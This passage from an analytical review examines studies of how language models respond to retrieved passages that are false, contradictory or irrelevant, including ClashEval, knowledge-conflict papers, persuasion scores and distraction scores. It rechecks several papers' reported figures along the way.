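The odds ratios printed beside those scores don't fit them either. GPT-5's odds of a correct answer are 0.73/0.27 = 2.7 on one type of question and 0.78/0.22 = 3.5 on the other, a ratio of about 0.76, but the reported ratio is 1.01 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.10). The ratio reported for Claude Sonnet 4 is 0.76, whereas its scores of 78% and 80% imply roughly 0.89. This might be a mistake in compiling the table, or the ratios and the scores might use different responses. In either case, the result is poor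 evidence that GPT-5 has less knowledge about companies than the smaller model in its family.

### How much correct passages help

According to the paper, correct passages improved every model's accuracy but didn't close the gaps between markets, and the gains were related to the model's parametric knowledge. This seems surprising, because a model that could simply take the answer from the passage would improve most where its parametric knowledge was weakest.

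However, the appendix tables don't support the claim. On industry questions, the accuracy reported for the correct passage is within one point of the no-passage baseline in all 53 groups. On headquarters questions, the researchers kept only summaries that mention the right city, yet the smallest Llama scored 30 ± 5% in its weakest group, compared with a baseline of 28%. This model readily follows false passages, as shown below, so it is hard to believe that having the right city in the prompt made almost no difference.

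Most likely, these tables actually show accuracy without a passage, recalculated for the questions that remained after filtering. Because opening paragraphs often omit the fact in question, the filter removed 61% of questions on founding year, 30% on headquarters and 86% on key people, but none on industry. The tables match the baseline almost exactly on industry and differ from it most on founding year and key people, as expected if only the set of questions had changed.

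The paper presents these tables as the data for its chart of the gains. If they are mislabelled, its conclusion that retrieval mainly helps where a model is already strong has little support. Even if the labels are correct, markets are hard to compare because the filter removed 73% of headquarters questions for Ghana and 17% for Germany. The study has only 33 Ghanaian companies, so about nine would remain.

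Another experiment suggests that regional gaps are small when the passage is good enough. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) had models judge 600 true and false statements, 100 from each of six regions. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the prompt included the news article that showed whether the statement was true. Like finding a city in a company summary, this is an easy reading task.

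The gap widened when models had to search Wikipedia themselves, because Wikipedia covered statements from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East less well. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots showed a similar gap, averaging 91.3% on questions about US and Canadian news but 79.3% on Hindi news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* attributes the Hindi result to searches that miss the right article and return an English one on the same broad topic. One chatbot, following an English source, answered that 10% of the world's merchant mariners are Indian, while the Hindi article gave 7%. For operators, uneven retrieval may be a bigger regional problem than models being unable to use a correct passage.

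### False passages do more harm than irrelevant ones

The misleading rate and the distraction rate both measure the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, so they are comparable within a group. The table compares them for headquarters questions in each model's strongest group, where few initial answers were lucky guesses.

| Model | Accuracy with no passage | Misleading rate | Distraction rate |
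|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 73 ± 2% | 30 ± 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 78 ± 2% | 4 ± 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 75 ± 1% | 27 ± 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 98% | 67 ± 2% | 1 ± 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 77 ± 2% | 0 ± 0% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 58 ± 1% | 1 ± 0% |

The GPT-5 models almost never changed a right answer because of a paragraph about another company. When the same kind of paragraph used the target company's name, GPT-5 lost 58% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 99% to about 42%. These models evidently rely heavily on a passage only when it appears to be about the company in the question.

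Size helped much less against false passages. GPT-5 was the most resistant model in the table, but GPT-5 mini did worse than nano, and the larger Llama did slightly worse than the smaller one. (The next section looks at whether a model's confidence in its own answer protects it.)

The false passages were also quite crude, so a model that knows Apple makes phones and computers could have noticed that the whole paragraph was wrong. Changing one fact in an otherwise accurate summary might mislead models more often. On the other hand, the prompt included no warning that the passage might be false, and a user may have a reason for asking about a text that describes a different Apple.

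Results on key people are harder to interpret, because most opening paragraphs don't name any of these people. The filter for this applied only to correct passages, so many "misleading" passages probably contained no false name. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4's misleading rate on these questions was often no higher than its distraction rate. In its weakest group, it lost 66 ± 5% of its right answers with misleading passages and 75 ± 5% with distracting ones.

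GPT-5 lost 47 ± 2% of its right answers about key people in its strongest group when given false passages and 1% when given irrelevant ones. If the passages didn't contain a false name, it can't have copied one in most of those cases. Perhaps it recognised the description as that of another company, such as Johnson & Johnson, and recalled that company's chief executive. If so, some of what the study describes as copying is stored knowledge applied to the wrong company.

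### How lucky guesses raise the distraction rate

Claude's 75% distraction rate in its weakest group is what we would expect from random guessing, even if the passage had no effect. Without a passage, its accuracy in that group was only 25%, the same as picking one of the four options at random. A second random pick on the questions it had answered correctly would get 75% of them wrong.

The same reasoning works for models that know some of the answers. Suppose a model knows a share k of them and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. Its accuracy without a passage is

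a = k + (1 − k)/4

Every lucky guess comes with three unlucky ones on average, so lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/3 of all questions. If the model guesses afresh the second time, three quarters of those go wrong, which is (1 − a)/4 of all questions. Dividing by the share that was right to begin with gives the distraction rate of a model that isn't distracted at all:

expected rate from guessing = (1 − a) / 4a

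This is 75% at an accuracy of 25%, 25% at an accuracy of 50%, and only about 3% at an accuracy of 90%.

Real models don't guess quite like this, but the formula's predictions are fairly close for an experiment with no passages. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options in a large set of four-option exam questions and counted how many right answers stayed right. Llama 3 70B Instruct initially scored 80.3% and lost 6.2% of its right answers, compared with a predicted 6.1%. Gemma 7B Instruct initially scored 51.7% and lost 26.5%, compared with a predicted 23.4%. The other eight models lost about as much as predicted or a few points more.

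These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern holds more widely. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 sets of questions, rotating the answer options. Less accurate models changed their choice more often (rank correlation −0.95). Within each set, the changes were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities.

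The next table applies the formula to groups from the Bloomberg appendix.

| Model and attribute | Accuracy with no passage | Expected from guessing | Reported distraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, key people | 25% | 75% | 75 ± 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, founding year | 26% | 71% | 60 ± 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, headquarters | 28% | 64% | 34 ± 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, headquarters | 76% | 8% | 30 ± 2% |
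| GPT-5 mini, key people | 46% | 29% | 27 ± 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, key people | 82% | 5% | 5 ± 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, founding year | 40% | 38% | 78 ± 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, founding year | 76% | 8% | 64 ± 2% |

The smallest Llama's distraction rates on headquarters are similar in its weakest and strongest groups, 34% and 30%. But guessing could account for all of the first and only about 8 points of the second. The clear evidence of distraction is in the markets the model knows well, which is easy to miss if one compares the raw rates. (A rate below the expected one, like the 34%, suggests that the model tends to repeat its guesses, perhaps because one option sounds more plausible.)

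GPT-5 mini's rates on key people fall from 27% to 5% as its accuracy rises. Guessing would produce almost the same fall without any distraction, so the fall may not show that the model is more robust in markets it knows better, which is how the researchers interpret this kind of pattern.

This can't explain Claude Sonnet 4's results on founding years. Even in its strongest group, it lost 64% of its right answers when it received a paragraph about another company, about eight times the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, lost none in its strongest group. So Claude seems to have had a real problem with irrelevant passages on these questions, although the test gives little indication of why.

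Lucky guesses also affect misleading rates. On founding years, the smallest Llama never scored above 35% without a passage, and most of its misleading rates, which range from 52% to 81%, are close to what guessing alone would produce. But for the GPT-5 models on headquarters, guessing alone would produce a rate under 1% in the strongest groups, so the false passages must account for nearly all of the 58–77% misleading rates.

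The study didn't repeat the run without a passage, which would have measured the effect of guessing directly. Another way to deal with guessing is to keep only questions that a model answers correctly repeatedly. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) required every model they tested to answer a question correctly at least 80% of the time before they added a false document. Of 142 suitable questions, 86 passed. A model guessing among four options would get at least four out of five attempts right only 1.6% of the time, so a filter like this removes nearly all lucky guesses.

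Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, propose a stricter standard that requires a model to answer every altered version of a question correctly. They rewrote each five-option medical question in 26 ways, for example by shuffling the options or replacing one with "none of the above". GPT-4o failed this standard on about 14% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The standard may be too strict for measuring knowledge, since one wrong answer in 26 disqualifies a question.

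Both filters would also remove most questions about companies that models know poorly, and with them much of the Bloomberg study's evidence on smaller markets. A repeat run would keep those questions and show how many answers change even when the prompt stays the same.

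## Passages that contradict what the model knows

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, changed a single value in an otherwise accurate document by increasing amounts. This tested how a model responds when one figure is wrong and how wrong the figure must be before the model rejects it. Bloomberg's worked example couldn't test either, because its false passage described a different company from start to finish.

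### How ClashEval works

The researchers collected pages from a medical reference site, the Associated Press and Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o write questions about them with short, exact answers. They then tested each model as follows:

1. The model answers the question without a document. If the model reports the probability of each token it generates, the average serves as a measure of its confidence.
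2. The researchers replace the correct value in the document with a false one. They make several versions, from slightly wrong to absurd.
3. The model answers again with one altered document in the prompt.
4. The researchers record whether it kept its first answer, adopted the false value or gave some other answer.

They also gave the models unaltered documents to see whether a model would use them to correct its own mistakes. Without this half of the test, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document.

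| Domain | Questions | Change to the correct value | GPT-4o, no document | GPT-4o, correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| News | 238 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 | 8.8% | 97.1% |
| Olympic records | 191 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 | 62.8% | 92.1% |
| Years | 200 | Moved by 20 to 100 years | 54.0% | 99.0% |
| Names | 200 | Slight, significant or comical | 44.5% | 99.0% |
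| Places | 200 | Slight, significant or comical | 57.5% | 92.5% |

The name Bob Green becomes Rob Greene after a slight change, Bilgorn Grevalle after a significant one and Blob Lawnface after a comical one. The news stories were from March 2024, too recent for the models to have learned. GPT-4o answered only about 21 of the news questions correctly from memory, so the test gives little evidence of how well it keeps to a correct answer about the news when a passage contradicts it.

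### How often models adopted the error

The table covers six models available in mid-2024. The first three columns of figures are for questions that the model answered correctly without a document and then saw with a false one. The last column is for questions that the model answered incorrectly without a document and then saw with a correct one.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false value | Gave another answer | Kept its wrong answer despite a correct document |
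|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 4.1% |

GPT-4o adopted the false value more often than Llama 3, but Llama 3 lost more of its right answers. If every answer in the "another answer" column was wrong, adding that column gives a misleading rate of about 79% for Llama 3, 67% for GPT-4o and 42% for Claude Opus, the lowest. Lucky guesses should matter less here than in the company test, because the models had to produce a dose or a name instead of picking one of four options.

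Wu and colleagues also report a much lower "context bias" for each model, such as 30.4% for GPT-4o, without explaining why it differs from the 60.8%. For all six models, the lower figure is half the higher one, to within rounding. This is probably because the lower figures are shares of both kinds of conflict combined, in equal numbers, although the paper's definition counts only cases where the model was right. The 60.8% is the appropriate measure of how often a false document overturns a right answer.

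The paper's accuracy scores range from 50.0% for Llama 3 to 74.3% for Claude Opus, and each is the average of a model's scores on the two halves of the test. A model that copied every document would get one half all right and the other all wrong, so it would score 50%, the same as Llama 3.

These results are for a single document. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar topics, GPT-4o adopted the false value 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% in the comparable run with one document. Some of the added documents may have contained the correct value, which would make the result less surprising. Claude Opus improved less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and the extra documents lowered its accuracy when it was given a correct document from 93.9% to 84.3%.

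### Confidence and implausibility

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 followed a document less often when they had been more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability of a model's first answer, the rate at which it followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the domain. Even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate by only 45 points.

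The protection may have been weak partly because the models' confidence was a poor guide to how often they were right. Llama 3 gave its answers an average probability of 73% but got 23% of them right. GPT-4o's average was lower, at 68%, but it got 47% right.

The models also adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth, and Claude Opus was about 30% less likely than GPT-4o to adopt a value that was equally far off. This resistance helps most with glaring mistakes, such as an Olympic 100-metre record of 96 seconds, and less with plausible ones, such as a drug dose that is 20% too high.

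In a separate test, GPT-4 relied less on documents with a "loose" prompt that encouraged it to use its judgement than with a "strict" one that required literal adherence. The drop was larger when the model was confident, which is desirable if confident answers are more often correct.

Wu and colleagues then used confidence to choose between the two answers. Their simplest method keeps the answer with the higher average probability. A better version compares percentiles, because probabilities with and without a document are distributed very differently. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

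The published bias figures seem to be half the true rates. If so, the better method cut GPT-4o's adoption of false values from 61% to 21%, but raised the rate at which the model kept a wrong answer despite a correct document from 4% to 17%. That is about 39 fewer errors per 100 false documents and about 13 more per 100 correct ones. So the method probably does more harm than good if documents that correct the model outnumber documents that mislead it by more than about three to one. That ratio seems easy to exceed in a system with decent sources, and Wu and colleagues say their test contains far more errors than a real document collection would.

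### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier researchers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether models rely on their memory or the passage. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, the passages and which answers the passages contradicted.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5 to answer questions from a retrieved passage, then tested it on passages in which they had replaced the answer with another name of the same type. When a passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, for example, the model still answered Germany. The version trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave it up to 75% of the time.

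Their main measure, the memorisation ratio, leaves out answers that match neither source:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

For the Natural Questions model, the ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. The model was therefore mostly repeating answers from fine-tuning and drawing little on general knowledge from pre-training. For answers seen in fine-tuning, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter version of T5 to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version.

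Poor passages in the training data also raised the ratio, as Li and colleagues later found with TriviaQA. Training on gold passages reduced it, and adding altered passages to the training data cut it from 27.1% to 1.9%. RoBERTa, which could only copy a span from the passage, almost never gave the original answer, though it often picked the wrong span.

The effect persisted when there were several passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports 2–15% memorisation even when every passage contained the substituted answer.

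Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage was part of the problem. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produces a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, so the rest of the sentence still fits the original answer. They instead had ChatGPT write a whole new passage supporting a different answer. They kept only the cases where the passage clearly supported that answer and where the tested model stuck to its own answer when shown its own explanation.

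They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Qwen-7B, two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna. When names in the passage were swapped, the models often kept their original answers, especially the three commercial models. When two coherent passages contradicted them, the models kept their answers in only 1.7–15.8% of the PopQA cases where they gave either their original answer or the one in the passages. Since the same models behaved so differently, the quality of the passage must explain much of the difference from Longpre and colleagues' results.

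The models weren't necessarily misled more than 84% of the time, because when a model's own answer was wrong, the new passage supported the correct one. ChatGPT had answered about as many PopQA questions wrongly as correctly, so many of its changed answers were probably improvements.

Xie and colleagues also report a strong confirmation bias when the prompt contained one passage supporting the model's own answer and one contradicting it, but the evidence for this is mixed. The models chose their own answer 43–65% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with no preference. For some models, the order of the passages mattered more. Llama 2 7B chose its own answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second.

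A test with very short evidence is more convincing. When the researchers cut the opposing passage down to its bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7% with the full passage. Shortening the passage that agreed with ChatGPT made almost no difference. A claim that matches stored knowledge seems to need much less support than one that contradicts it.

### Real documents and wrong memories

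People often add documents to a prompt because the model's own answer is wrong or out of date. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) therefore kept only questions that a model got wrong without a passage, then supplied a real passage containing the right answer. They used six datasets and tested Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2.

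Llama 2 7B, Mistral and Mixtral kept their wrong answers only 0.1–6.2% of the time, but they didn't always switch to the correct one. On average, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer 77% of the time and a different wrong answer 21% of the time, so reading errors were a much larger problem than keeping the original answer.

Models rarely kept a wrong answer that the passage contradicted, but they were more likely to do so when that answer appeared somewhere in the passage. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. For example, one passage says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory, and it kept that answer. When Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage 33–88% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 5–28% across all its conflict cases.

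To test whether the wrong answer's presence was the cause, they added it after the passage under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, Llama 2 7B then kept its wrong answer 12.0% of the time instead of 0.4%, and its correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. Mixtral kept its wrong answer 2.8% of the time, up from 0.1%.

This shows that the added words did harm, but any plausible answer placed just before the question might distract a model. Adding a wrong answer that the model had not given earlier would show how much of the harm depends on memory. Removing the wrong answer from the passages was less informative. It slightly lowered the number of kept answers, but the models mostly switched to other wrong answers.

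The table puts the designs side by side.

| Study | Answer that the passage contradicts | Passage | How often the model kept its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | One the model gave correctly with the original passage | Original with a name swapped | Up to 20% (trained on Natural Questions) or 75% (NewsQA) |
| Xie and colleagues | A stable answer from memory, right or wrong | Two coherent passages written by ChatGPT | 1.7–15.8% on PopQA |
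| Kortukov and colleagues | A wrong answer from memory | Genuine, with the right answer | 0.1–6.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | A right answer from memory | Genuine, with one value altered | 21–59% |
| Wu and colleagues | A wrong answer from memory | Genuine, with the right answer | 4–7% |

The last two rows suggest that much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether the model was initially right. The same six models kept 21–59% of their right answers but only 4–7% of their wrong ones, which is close to what Kortukov and colleagues found for wrong answers. A model is probably less confident when it is wrong, and a true passage is usually more plausible than a false one. Both would make it give up wrong answers more readily.

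The instructions also contributed, because Kortukov and colleagues' prompt told the model to extract the answer directly from the passage, which leaves little room for answering from memory. Their conclusion that models rarely ignore conflicting documents in practice is reasonable for collections of trusted documents, but it should not reassure anyone when the documents might be false.

### Measuring persuasion and susceptibility

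All these rates count only answers that change, so they would miss a passage that cut a model's confidence in the right answer from 95% to 55% without changing its answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores based on the probabilities of all possible answers.

The persuasion score measures how much one context c changes the answers to a question q about a particular entity, such as a person or place:

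persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × ln[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a with that context, and p(a | q) is its average probability across all the contexts in the test. The sum runs over all answers. A score of zero means the context made no difference, and larger scores mean larger changes. Scores are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

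susceptibility(q) = Σ꜀ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

It measures how easily context in general can sway the model on that question. Suppose that a model can name only two directors for *The Dark Knight*, and that a quarter of the contexts falsely name Spielberg while the rest are irrelevant:

| Context | Share of contexts | Nolan | Spielberg | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 25% | 50% | 50% | 0.223 |
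| Irrelevant | 75% | 90% | 10% | 0.037 |
| Average | – | 80% | 20% | – |

The false context scores 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats. The model's susceptibility on this question is 0.25 × 0.223 + 0.75 × 0.037, or about 0.08 nats. For an obscure film, the false context might make the model certain of Spielberg, while the irrelevant contexts leave it 80% sure of the true director. The model's susceptibility would then be about 0.30 nats.

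Du and colleagues applied the scores to six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 122 types of fact. Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were almost always more persuasive than those that didn't. In one model they studied closely, susceptibility was lower for entities that appeared more often in the training data. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that models are better at recalling facts about popular subjects.

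A high persuasion score doesn't mean the model believed the context. With the same 80% average, a true sentence that made the model certain of Nolan would score ln(1/0.8) = 0.223 nats, the same as the false one. This may partly explain why the score only sometimes matched actual changes of answer. With open questions, contexts whose answer the model adopted scored significantly higher than contexts that left its original answer in place for 59% of fact types. With yes-or-no questions, this was true for only 34%.

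Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, use a targeted score that measures how far a context moves the model's answers towards a chosen target. This score seems the better choice for testing false passages, because the experimenter knows which wrong answer the passage supports.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Whether a passage should persuade the model depends on the task. As the first section described, a plausible contradiction cut GPT-5.2's accuracy to 33.7% when it had to answer from memory. Sun and colleagues found that the model still scored 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible, such as a passage attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to an alien dance party. So implausible passages still misled the model less easily, even though it was about a year and a half newer than those in ClashEval.

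The tests covered GPT-5.2 and five open models: Mistral 7B, two sizes of OLMo 2 and two of Qwen2.5. Conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge had little effect when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage. It lowered scores whenever the task needed knowledge from either source, including when the model had to report both its own answer and the passage's.

Repeating a passage made it more influential. When the prompt contained one passage that agreed with the model's own answer and one that plausibly contradicted it, the model was supposed to report both answers. On average, 37% of the errors gave only the model's own answer and 23% gave only the contradictory one. Repeating the contradictory passage changed those shares to 15% and 48%. A RAG system that retrieves several copies of the same false claim could therefore mislead a model more than a system that removes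 duplicates, even though the extra copies add no evidence.

Conflict can also distort the scoring of these experiments, because many researchers use a language model as the judge. One passage gave dangerous advice, such as treating toothache with motor oil. The response followed the passage and matched the reference answer, which was only that toothache can be treated at home, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge like this would make models look worse at following false passages than they are.

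### Size, training and wording

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) examines what determines whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. It covers 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The basic prompt states, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. The study uses 47,299 such prompts about capitals and also tests five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book.

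Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often, though the families differed a lot. This is partly because small models had memorised fewer answers. Without a contradicting passage, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any book's author, so their repeating the false author is not evidence that they favour the context over memorised answers.

Seventeen of the 31 models also relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries, but the two largest Qwen3 models did not. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two may have been trained on so much text that they store facts about even rarely mentioned countries well. Training after the base stage lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3.

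Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the context more often, which supports Xie and colleagues. Unrelated text had much less predictable effects. Inserting a paragraph on plant cells between the false statement and the question made one Pythia model follow the context 93% of the time, up from 29%, but lowered a Ministral 3 model's rate by as much as 39 points.

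The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The change is somewhat reasonable, since "Of course" may signal that the answer is common knowledge. But a researcher who used only one of these prompts would have concluded that the model always follows its context, or that it almost never does. The exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use, because Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without the chat format that most assistants expect and allowed only ten tokens for an answer.

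The wording of a false claim also affects how persuasive it is. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed false claims in 19 ways and analysed the responses of 16 Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language and appeals to authority were more persuasive than average, while weak claims ("might be") and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive.

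Some of this is correct reading, since a person who says that their brother believes London is the capital of France hasn't claimed that it is. The effect of an appeal to authority is more worrying, because anyone who plants a false document can add one. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were generally harder to persuade, but there were exceptions. For example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed the false claims more often than the base version did.

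## Which irrelevant passages do the most harm

A true passage can still lead a model to a wrong answer. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. They gave it one passage with the right answer, April 2005, and another about a later dub, which reached the same channel in September 2007. The model answered September 29, 2007. A passage on an unrelated subject, such as phone software, would probably have done less harm, and several teams have tried to measure how much the kind of irrelevant passage matters.

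### Related and random passages

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier comparison that used 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. Each model received the gold passage along with either top search results that lacked the answer or random passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B when the gold passage came directly before the question. With no passages, its accuracy was 11.2%.

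| Passages added to the gold one | Related | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |

Related passages did far more harm than random ones, and adding 14 random passages raised accuracy slightly. With eight random passages, the accuracy of another model, MPT, rose from 21.5% to 29.1%. Cuconasu and colleagues concluded that a RAG system may do best with a few retrieved passages and random text in the remaining space.

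But in their other tests, random text lowered the accuracy of a third model, Falcon, in every arrangement. With the gold passage at the far end of the prompt, 14 random passages also cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 35.3%.

The benefit of random text seems to have come mostly from the prompt. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original results and then changed the setup. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the passages lacked one, and the software cut off every response after 15 tokens. Under these conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone, because most of its outputs were placeholder text such as a row of underscores. With 14 random passages, it produced more real answers and scored 67.9%.

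Mazuryk and colleagues then removed the length instruction and the "NO-RES" option, used each model's chat format and allowed 100 tokens. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. The five models they tested lost 0.2 to 2.6 points. Under a different instruction, only Qwen2.5 7B still gained from random text, by about 2 points. Random passages therefore seem nearly harmless in short prompts with a sensible setup, and there is little reason to add them on purpose.

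### A score for distraction

Related passages also differ from one another, so Amiraz and colleagues treat distraction as a matter of degree. They show a model a question and one irrelevant passage. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage, not from its own knowledge, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The score is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

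distraction score = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A score near 0 means the model almost certainly abstains, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers. In practice, the score comes from the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

One test question was which film has Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, but an irrelevant passage describes a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A passage's score is one minus the model's probability of abstaining. Llama 3.2 3B had a 3.2% probability of abstaining with this passage, which gives a score of 0.968. The score was only 0.043 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. A second passage, about other Nelson songs in other films, scored 0.023 for Llama 3.2 3B.

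The difference also appeared when the gold passage was present. Falcon 3 3B answered correctly when the gold passage was paired with the one about other songs. When it was paired with the one about the mistaken belief, the model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the passage about the belief describes that answer as wrong.

### Where the distractors come from

Amiraz and colleagues wanted highly distracting passages for every question, including questions for which an ordinary search finds none. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds:

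| Type | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Covers a close topic without giving the answer | Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, it gives his son's date of birth |
| Hypothetical | Describes a situation in which the answer would be different | Asked about the traditional gift for a fifth anniversary, it describes hunting trips in ancient Rome |
| Negation | Mentions a wrong answer and denies it | It calls it a misconception that students pay no tax on earnings |
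| Modal | Offers a wrong answer as uncertain | It suggests that the pyramids may have been built with a sloping embankment |

On average, the modal passages were the most distracting of the four types, and the related-topic passages were the least. So being on topic is only part of what makes a passage distracting, and containing a wrong answer of the right kind seems to matter too, even when the answer comes with a warning.

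They also modified the search itself. Before looking for the passages whose vectors best matched the question's, they subtracted the vector of the correct answer:

search vector = question vector − λ × answer vector

The search is meant to find passages that are close to the question but far from its answer, and λ controls how strongly it avoids the answer. At λ = 0.5 the results were almost the same as those of an ordinary search, and at λ = 2 many were off the subject, so λ was set to 1. Even at that setting, the passages were less distracting on average than ordinary search results.

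Ordinary search followed by reranking, in which a second model reorders the top results, produced the most distracting passages on average. But for about 48% of the questions, one of the other methods found a more distracting passage. A test that uses only search results would therefore miss many of the passages most likely to cause errors.

### Better search and worse distractors

Among irrelevant search results, the highest-ranked ones had the highest distraction scores, and those near the top scored even higher after reranking. Amiraz and colleagues argue that an irrelevant passage reaches the top only if it has features that mislead the search system, and that the same features can then mislead the model that writes the answer.

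Cuconasu and colleagues had seen a small effect of the same kind. They replaced their retriever with ADORE, a retriever trained specifically to reject passages that look relevant but aren't. Llama 2 scored 40.7% with one related passage beside the gold one, compared with 42.8% when the original retriever chose the related passage.

These comparisons aren't a reason to choose a weaker search, because they look only at failed searches, and a better search fails less often. When Cuconasu and colleagues tested retrieved passages without guaranteeing a gold one, a keyword search called BM25 had an answer among its top four results for 52.4% of questions, compared with 47.8% for their usual retriever. Llama 2 was 3–4 points more accurate on average with BM25. Still, the bad results that remain after a search is improved may do harm.

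### What the score misses

A model can fail to abstain because it knows the answer. Suppose a model is given the passage about Heath Ledger playing the Joker and asked who directed *The Dark Knight*, and it ignores the instruction and answers "Christopher Nolan" from memory. The passage gets a high distraction score, although it has caused no error. The distraction rate counts that answer as a success.

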